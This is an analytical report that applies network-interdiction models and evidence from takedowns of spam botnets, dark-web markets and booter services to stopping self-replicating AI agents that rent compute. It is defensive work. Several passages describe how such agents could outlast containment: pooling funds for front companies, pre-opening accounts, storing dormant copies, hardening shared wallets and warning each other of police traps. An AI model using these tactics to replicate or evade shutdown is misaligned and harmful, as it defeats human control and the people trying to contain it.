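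Israeli and Wood solve large cases by alternating between two problems. The first is to find the best plan against a short list of known routes. The second is to find the shortest route that remains under that plan, which is then added to the list. The process stops when this route is as long as the length calculated in the first problem. Extra constraints rule out many plans, but they can rule out every optimal plan only if the search has already found one. Another version looks for a set of steps that includes at least one from every short route found so far. These methods were orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole program directly.

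In planning against AI agents, finding out which routes they can use and what each one costs them would probably be much harder than computing which suppliers to close. With 20 suppliers there are only about a million combinations of closures, few enough to check one by one.

### An example with three routes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can start a copy of itself on a GPU marketplace for 10, at a neocloud for 12, or at a large cloud for 30. These prices cover everything the copy needs during its lifetime. Each copy earns 20 and spends it all on new copies, so the reproduction number R is 20 divided by the cost of the cheapest open route. Agents pay for the marketplace and the neocloud with money from the same cryptocurrency exchange, while the large cloud requires a person to lend the agent an identity and a card.

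| What the defender closes | Cheapest route left | R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2.0 |
| Marketplace | 12 | 1.67 |
| Neocloud | 10 | 2.0 |
| Marketplace and neocloud | 30 | 0.67 |
| Exchange | 30 | 0.67 |

Every copy starts on the marketplace, so a defender who traced detected copies to their compute suppliers would see no sign that the neocloud mattered. Yet closing the marketplace alone lowers R by only a sixth. Closing the neocloud alone has no effect, but it is essential when the marketplace is closed too.

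Closing the exchange stops growth in one move because every route cheaper than 20 passes through it. The exchange is a chokepoint even if it handles only a tiny share of all cryptocurrency trade, whereas closing a large exchange that the agents don't need would not slow their growth.

The exchange is a chokepoint only while the agents can't replace it. If another exchange added 3 to the cost of each copy, the marketplace route would cost 13 and R would be 1.54. The replacement would have to add more than 10 to prevent growth. The result also depends on what copies earn. If each earned 40, they could use the large cloud and still grow, with an R of 1.33.

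A defender could also raise costs without closing anything. To bring R below 1, it would need to add more than 10 to the price on the marketplace and more than 8 at the neocloud, or more than 10 at the exchange alone. Legitimate customers would pay the same increase unless the defender could apply it only to agents.

Refusals raise an agent's costs more selectively. If each failed attempt on the marketplace costs the agent 1, the marketplace would have to refuse about 91% of its attempts, or ten for every success, to raise the cost of a copy to 20. If a failed attempt cost 5, perhaps because the agent had to buy a new identity each time, refusing two-thirds would be enough. The neocloud would need similar checks, or the agents would move there.

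### Secret and random checks

The games above assume that the opponent sees the defender's move before choosing a route. A defender who can keep a check secret may do better. Suppose the marketplace detects and shuts down 60% of new copies before they earn anything. A copy that doesn't know this spends its 20 on two attempts and produces 0.8 surviving copies on average, so the population shrinks. If it knew, it would go to the neocloud, where R is 1.67. The advantage lasts only until the agents notice how many of their copies disappear.

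An opponent may also know how the defender usually behaves without knowing what it will do today. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) models this case with an evader who crosses a network while an inspector watches one edge. The model is a simplified version of efforts by the United States and its allies to intercept drugs on rivers, roads and air routes in Latin America and the Caribbean. If the inspector always watched the same edge, the evader would avoid it, so both sides do best to choose at random with carefully set probabilities.

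The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but Washburn and Wood found the best strategies without listing them all. Let p_k be the chance of detection if the evader uses edge k while the inspector is there, and f_k the chance that the evader uses it. An inspector at k catches the evader with probability p_k f_k. To keep this probability at or below D on every edge, the evader needs f_k ≤ D/p_k. This is a maximum-flow problem with capacity 1/p_k on each edge, and the lowest possible D is 1 divided by the maximum flow. The inspector should watch the edges of the minimum-capacity cut, each with a probability proportional to 1/p_k.

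Suppose an inspection catches 80% of agents on the marketplace and 40% at the neocloud. The capacities are 1.25 and 2.5, so the best random strategy catches 1/3.75, or about 27%, whichever route the agents take. The inspector spends two-thirds of its time at the neocloud, where inspection is less effective, because otherwise the agents would prefer that route. If an inspection at the shared exchange catches 50%, the inspector should stay there all the time, even though each inspection is less reliable than one at the marketplace.

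Random inspection is useful when inspections are scarce, for example if a small team of experts audits one provider's customers at a time. Automated checks can run at every provider at once, so the defender has less need to choose among providers.

### Failed closures and unknown routes

A defender can't be sure that a closure will work. Wood, Morton and Cormican (1998) studied a version of the flow problem in which each attempt to close an edge may fail, and the defender minimizes the expected maximum flow. In the three-route example, suppose each attempt independently has a 75% chance of success. Trying to close the marketplace and the neocloud then has a 56% chance of stopping growth, because both attempts must work, while trying to close just the exchange has a 75% chance.

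The average R can mislead a defender who wants to stop growth. Closing the exchange gives an average R of exactly 1, but the actual R is either 0.67 or 2, so the population either shrinks or doubles with every generation. For self-copying agents, a defender should care more about the chance that R falls below 1 than about the average.

An unknown route is a more serious problem. A defender who knows every route and its cost can be confident that an agent will do no better than the model predicts, because the model already assumes the agent's best reply. But if a route is missing from the model, the agent may take it and do better than predicted.

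A defender could discover routes by closing the one in use and watching where the agents go next, much as Israeli and Wood's method adds one route to its list at a time. But the population keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose a generation lasts a week, 10 copies are running, and the defender takes four weeks to find and close each route. There are 160 copies when the marketplace closes and about 1,230 when the neocloud closes. The population then shrinks by a third each week and takes about 18 weeks to die out. If the defender needed only one week for each closure, the population would peak at about 33 copies.

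Agents might also use this time to open new routes. Suppose they could open another route, perhaps by setting up a front company, for a one-off cost of 500 plus 12 per copy. A single copy earns only 20 per generation and could not afford this, but 160 copies earn 3,200. If they pooled their money, they could prepare the new route before the defender closed the old ones. A defender who acts early will therefore have fewer routes to close later.

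A defender can also prepare by protecting an existing route. *How to Defend a Network* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2015) describes the best attack and defence in terms of separators and transversals. A separator is a set of nodes whose removal disconnects the network. A transversal includes at least one node from each separator, so if all its nodes are protected, the attacker cannot remove any complete separator.

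In the three-route example, the agents have a network to protect. A defender can cut off the cheap routes by closing either the exchange or both the marketplace and the neocloud. To keep a cheap route open, the agents would have to secure the exchange and one of the two compute suppliers. A backup exchange alone would not be enough, because the defender could still close both suppliers.

Other models vary what the players know and what they are trying to achieve. Hohzaki and Tanaka (2017), in *Effects of a Player's Awareness of Information Acquisition and Ability to Change*, study attackers trying to get through a network past defenders, and compare cases where the players can and can't learn new information and change their plans. *A Dynamic Network Interdiction Problem* combines the defender's costs, the opponent's maximum flow and the opponent's penalties from interdiction into one measure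 of regret, and minimizes its largest value.

### Rounds of attack and rebuilding

Nagaraja and Anderson, in *The topology of covert conflict* (2006), simulated attacks on a network that keeps rebuilding itself. The network started with 400 nodes, grown by a rule that produces hubs. In each round, an attacker destroyed 10 nodes, 10 replacements joined, and the surviving nodes could rearrange their connections. The attacker could see the whole network, but each node had information only about the part it was connected to, and separated parts could not rejoin.

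Simply replacing the lost nodes hardly helped. When the attacker removed the most connected nodes, the network broke up after two rounds if there were no replacements, three if replacements connected at random, and four if they were more likely to connect to well-connected nodes.

These networks broke up after two rounds had removed only 5% of their nodes. By the exact percolation condition, a large network grown with three edges per new node should break up only after losing about a third. Nagaraja and Anderson grew their networks from 40 initial nodes and don't say how these were connected, so a few of them may have become unusually dominant hubs. The comparison between strategies is therefore more informative than the number of rounds.

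In the next defense, a threatened hub could recruit several other nodes and share its outside connections equally among the group. In one version, the group formed a ring, with each member connected to two others. Rings delayed the collapse until about the twelfth round, but the network then fell apart almost completely and ended up worse off than with random replacement. In another version, the group formed a clique, with each member connected to all the others. Cliques worked much better. The attacker cut off a few nodes in each round, but the rest of the network stayed connected.

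The attacker did better against cliques by targeting nodes with high betweenness, which lie on many of the shortest paths. The largest component stayed at about 400 nodes until round 14, then suddenly split and remained at about 200. Paths between nodes grew longer during those 14 rounds, but an attacker who measured only the size of the largest component would have seen no progress. Larger cliques protected the network better. After the split, the largest component had about 150 nodes with cliques of 8 and almost 300 with cliques of 20.

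Nagaraja and Anderson also tested delegation, in which a node with too many connections appoints one neighbour as its deputy, connects the deputy to a second neighbour, and drops its own connection to the second. Delegation alone delayed the network's breakup until about round 14. It worked slowly, so the network had to start delegating about 20 rounds before the attack. Networks that delegated beforehand and formed cliques once the attack began split later and kept a larger component than networks that only formed cliques.

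AI agents could use similar methods to protect things they control, such as a shared wallet or a computer that coordinates their work. They couldn't split a large cloud provider into a clique, but they could spread their accounts across several providers. In the simulations, replacement is free and the network always recruits as many nodes as it loses. But self-copying agents would have to pay for replacements, so a defender could slow recovery by raising the cost of new copies.

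Breaking up the connections between agents might not stop them from multiplying. Nagaraja and Anderson count an attack as successful when it divides the network, but a copy with its own money and model can keep making copies without contacting the others. Their results are more relevant to groups of agents that depend on shared funds or coordination.

### Applying the models to AI agents

Nobody appears to have published an interdiction model of self-copying AI agents as of October 2026. Existing models address problems such as drug smuggling, military supply and infrastructure protection. The assumption that the opponent quickly finds the best remaining route may fit AI agents better than smugglers, because one copy can pass on what it has learned to all the others with almost no effort.

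To use such a model, a defender would need estimates of what each route costs and how often attempts succeed. Researchers posing as customers could measure these at compute suppliers, much as test purchases revealed which banks processed payments for spammers. A copy's earnings would be harder to estimate and could change as models improve.

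## What takedowns of online crime show about replacement

An interdiction model needs an assumption about how quickly an opponent finds another route. Online crime offers some evidence, because police and internet companies have often removed a large supplier while researchers were measuring the activity that depended on it.

### McColo and the volume of spam

On November 11, 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a California firm that hosted the control servers of six major botnets (networks of infected computers controlled remotely). *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints about McColo's customers had achieved nothing until the carriers saw the results of a Washington Post investigation. *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* (Schneier) quotes an estimate that machines at McColo coordinated about 75% of all spam.

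Spam fell immediately. Google's *2008* (2009) reports a 70% drop at the company's email filters. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, saw a drop of about 60%. Other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from people who counted only mail that got past such lists. The lists had already been stopping much of the botnets' mail, so the rest changed less. At a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, Clayton found that mail to nonexistent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000.

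One expert whom Schneier quotes expected spam to recover in about a week, but it took four months. By late January 2009, Google reported that spam had risen 156% since November. If that rise is measured from the low point, spam was back to about 77% of its earlier level. It fully recovered in the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009).

Spam volume recovered after the McColo shutdown partly through different botnets. Bradley Anstis of the security firm M86 said in eWEEK (2009) that the Srizbi botnet never recovered, while Rustock gradually did. Computerwoche's *Two big botnets gone but replacements step up* reported that previously small or obscure botnets also grew. DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, found fewer spammers after the shutdown even though spam volume had recovered.

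McColo also got back online for a few hours through another carrier, Telia, and Spamhaus saw the bots start sending spam again. The computers were still infected and needed only a working control server.

Later disconnections achieved less. Spam recovered in under a month after the hosting firm 3FN went offline and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). In 2009, Google had suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less, or were holding back capacity to avoid exposing a new host. Defenders then targeted the botnets themselves, but Google saw little improvement. Spammers who lose a botnet "simply buy, rent, or deploy another," Google wrote in a passage quoted by The Register (2010).

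### Where sellers went after AlphaBay and Hansa

In 2017 police tried to choose where displaced criminals would go. AlphaBay and Hansa were the two leading dark-web markets, where anonymous sellers offer drugs and other illegal goods. German police arrested Hansa's two administrators. According to *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), by IDPC, a network of drug policy organizations, Dutch police then copied Hansa's database and changed its code to collect more information. They secretly ran the market from June 20.

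About two weeks later, a US-led operation closed AlphaBay. Users who left it for Hansa joined a market that the police controlled. The police closed Hansa on July 20, after intercepting hundreds of deliveries, according to DutchNews.nl's *Police takeover of ‘dark web’ marketplace sends shock waves through underworld* (2017).

Many sellers and buyers moved to a third site, Dream Market. Van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues found in *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* that its user base nearly doubled in eight months to almost 16,000, with a steep rise in July. The security firm Cyberint compared listings on the remaining markets between July 24 and 31. IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost* reported that listings on some of them rose by nearly 30%, although total sales seemed to have fallen. The case is better evidence of where people went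 than of how much trade disappeared or for how long, because the listings cover only one week.

At first, 54% of the sellers who moved to Dream Market kept both their username and their encryption key, according to TNW (2017). Keeping them preserved the sellers' reputations but also let police link their old and new accounts. After the police revealed that they had run Hansa, many more sellers switched to new identities.

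Chua (2021), in *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web*, tried to separate the effects of the two closures by measuring how much sellers gained from a good reputation. Buyers who trust a market less should rely more on a seller's record. By this measure, the police takeover of Hansa significantly reduced trust on Dream Market, but the ordinary closure of AlphaBay did not.

### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

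A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for around $10 to $20 a month. Police have repeatedly acted against booters, and researchers have measured the results unusually well.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used decoy machines to count a common type of attack. The attacker sends other machines small requests that appear to come from the victim, and those machines send the victim much larger replies. The study fitted a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, then estimated how far the number fell below that baseline after particular events. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later waves of seizures using four sets of attack data and records of visits to the seized sites.

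| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 domain names, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 49 domain names, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
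| Police seize 13 domain names, May 2023 | Minimal | None clear | Vu and colleagues |

The first three estimates are less certain than they look. Collier and colleagues identified periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched them to events, so some matches may be coincidences. In their model, attacks also fell by 40% around the sentencing of the people behind one botnet, more than after any takedown, although they conclude that news of court cases has no consistent effect.

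The December 2018 seizures took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest. The third then held about 60% of the market. Smaller booters also gained some customers, but a sudden influx can overwhelm a small booter and stop it working properly. Attacks began to grow again in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name, and the market eventually recovered.

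The seizures of December 2022 hit 48 booters, about half of those operating, and 25 of them came back, typically within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back. Nine of them had also been seized in the first wave, and these typically took only an hour to get the site running after buying a new domain name. The share of seized domain names registered in the United States had fallen from 88% to 69%, so American authorities could easily seize fewer of them.

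*Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that two major booters survived both waves of takedowns and stayed steady. No booter suddenly captured the market this time. Most visitors to the seized sites may not have known where else to go, since 75% of the internet addresses that visited one seized site never visited another.

Customers don't always follow a supplier, even when it survives. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS, a large booter, through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably remained profitable anyway.

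### Hosting spread across ordinary firms

McColo was vulnerable because so many botnets kept their control servers there. Bulletproof hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints, later became harder to isolate. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* describes hosts that resell machines from many ordinary providers, whose networks also serve legitimate customers. Blocking a whole provider would harm many of those customers.

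*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) examined one such business, MaxiDed, using records that police had seized from its servers. Customers used MaxiDed's marketplace to rent machines from hundreds of legitimate hosting firms. The researchers found few chokepoints in its supply, because losing any one of these firms would have made little difference. But its profit margins were thin, and even a small increase in costs might have put it out of business. Police could also close the marketplace itself, and did, but its suppliers would still have machines to rent to the next reseller.

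### Operation Endgame

The largest current campaign, Operation Endgame, began in 2024. It targets malware that steals passwords or installs other malicious programs, such as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

In June 2026 police and companies acted against the SocGholish, Amadey and StealC malware. They targeted 326 servers and 142 domain names and froze more than €41 million in cryptocurrency, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks*. They also cleaned 14,971 websites that had been spreading SocGholish. Microsoft had linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May.

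StealC's operators rebuilt their system. Much of the new one ran at a bulletproof host that German and Dutch police shut down in late October, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that the next round, in November, took another 102 StealC servers, along with servers for Gootloader and CastleRAT. Europol's announcement of that round mentioned no arrests, according to Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026).

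Investigators say the operation has disrupted 17 malicious programs, produced 47 arrest warrants and seized or frozen more than €270 million since 2024. These figures don't measure how many infections it prevented, and no independent estimate of its effect on infections or ransomware seems to exist yet. StealC returned within five months, which suggests that seizing servers delayed StealC but did not end it.

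### Criminal networks that reorganize

Removing people can have a similar result. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn and colleagues (2014) combined Dutch police intelligence with simulations in which a criminal network replaced the members it lost. They found that the network could recover from targeted attacks and become more efficient, but that replacing members also made it more exposed, which gave police new opportunities. They therefore recommended acting early, before a network had organized itself to withstand losses.

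A later study with the Dutch police also found that networks adapt. Arresting key people can split a network, but the remaining members regroup into smaller, more organized groups (University of Amsterdam, *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks*, 2025). Both results come from models of how criminals choose new partners. They are evidence that removing the most connected members can backfire, but they don't show how often it does.

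### When removal lasted longer

A supplier's size is a poor guide to how long its removal will have an effect. Closing Webstresser, the largest booter, had a measurable effect for only three weeks. The forum section closed in 2016 sold no attacks itself, but customers used it to find and compare booters, and its closure had an effect for 13 weeks. It had no good substitute. A replacement forum opened a few months later but attracted only about 800 members before it closed.

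Takedowns also work better when their targets are slow to return. Losing a merchant account hurt spam sellers much more than losing a domain name hurts a booter, especially when a brand owner pursued each new account.

Takedowns can make customers distrust booters even after the sites return. Booters that came back after the 2022 seizures had 80–90% fewer visitors, even though most used names very similar to their old ones. British police had also set up fake booters, which gave customers a reason to doubt any new site. Vu and colleagues found signs in online discussions that the repeated pressure made users feel less safe and led some operators to quit.

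Takedowns have to be repeated often to keep attacks down. The two recent waves against booters were 20 weeks apart. If each had cut attacks by 20–40% for six weeks, the average reduction over the 20 weeks would have been only 6–12%. The second wave had a much smaller effect than that, probably because the operators who came back after the first had learned how to recover. Acting again before a supplier has fully recovered might work better, but no case here tests this properly.

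Arrests can keep an operator from reopening but don't stop competitors. Police arrested Webstresser's alleged administrators, but the market recovered within weeks. After authorities charged the administrators of the Garantex cryptocurrency exchange, its customers moved to a successor. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to have its full effect.

### What might carry over to AI agents

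Nobody has taken down a population of self-copying AI agents, so any lesson for them is an inference from crimes run by people.

A temporary interruption could do more damage to a population of agents than to a spam business. Spammers could wait for months because their computers stayed infected, but copies of an agent stop running when they can't pay for compute. Suppose 100 copies are running, a generation lasts one week, and the loss of a supplier lowers the reproduction number R to 0.7. If R stayed at 0.7 for 17 weeks, about as long as spam took to recover, the expected number of copies would fall below one. With four-week generations, about 22 would remain. If the agents found another supplier within two days, as spammers did after the Real Host takedown, the interruption would hardly affect them.

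Agents might well switch that fast. Some booter operators kept spare domain names ready, and an agent could open accounts with several providers before it needed them. It could also save its files in cheap storage and restart later, much as the McColo botnets resumed when their control servers briefly came back online. A defender would therefore need to find stored copies as well as running ones.

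Warnings and fear of arrest would not deter the software itself, so one of the cheaper tools used against booters would not work on it. In 2017 and 2018, British police bought search advertisements telling people that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while the advertisements ran, even as attacks on American targets kept rising. Warnings and prosecutions could still discourage people from releasing agents, lending them identities, or reselling GPUs to them.

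Losing trust would matter only to some agents. A booter that reopens has to win back its customers, but an agent that rents machines can change provider without losing any. An agent that earns its rent through freelance work might lose its reputation if a website closed its account. Like the sellers on Dream Market, it would then have to choose between keeping a name that investigators could follow and starting again without a track record.

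Police could also copy the Hansa operation by running their own GPU marketplace before closing the one that agents use. Agents that moved to the police marketplace would reveal their wallets and software, and the police could shut them all down at once. But an agent that discovered the trap could warn the others much faster than criminals could warn each other.

Hardware is the clearest reason to expect slower replacement. A botnet runs on its victims' computers and needs only a few cheap control servers, whereas every copy of an agent that runs its own model needs a GPU, which rents for about 25 times as much as a spammer's server did in 2010. This might not matter for small populations of agents, but larger ones might depend on a reseller that, like MaxiDed, gathers machines from many legitimate firms and asks its customers no questions. Closing that reseller could have a large effect if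 nobody else offered the same service, and higher costs might drive it out of business anyway.

Defenders would also find it harder to tell whether a takedown had worked. Spam reaches millions of inboxes and booters leave traces on decoy machines, but a copy of an AI agent that rents a GPU and writes articles produces nothing comparable to count. Defenders would need a way to estimate the number of running copies before closing a supplier, or they could mistake agents that had moved for agents that had stopped.
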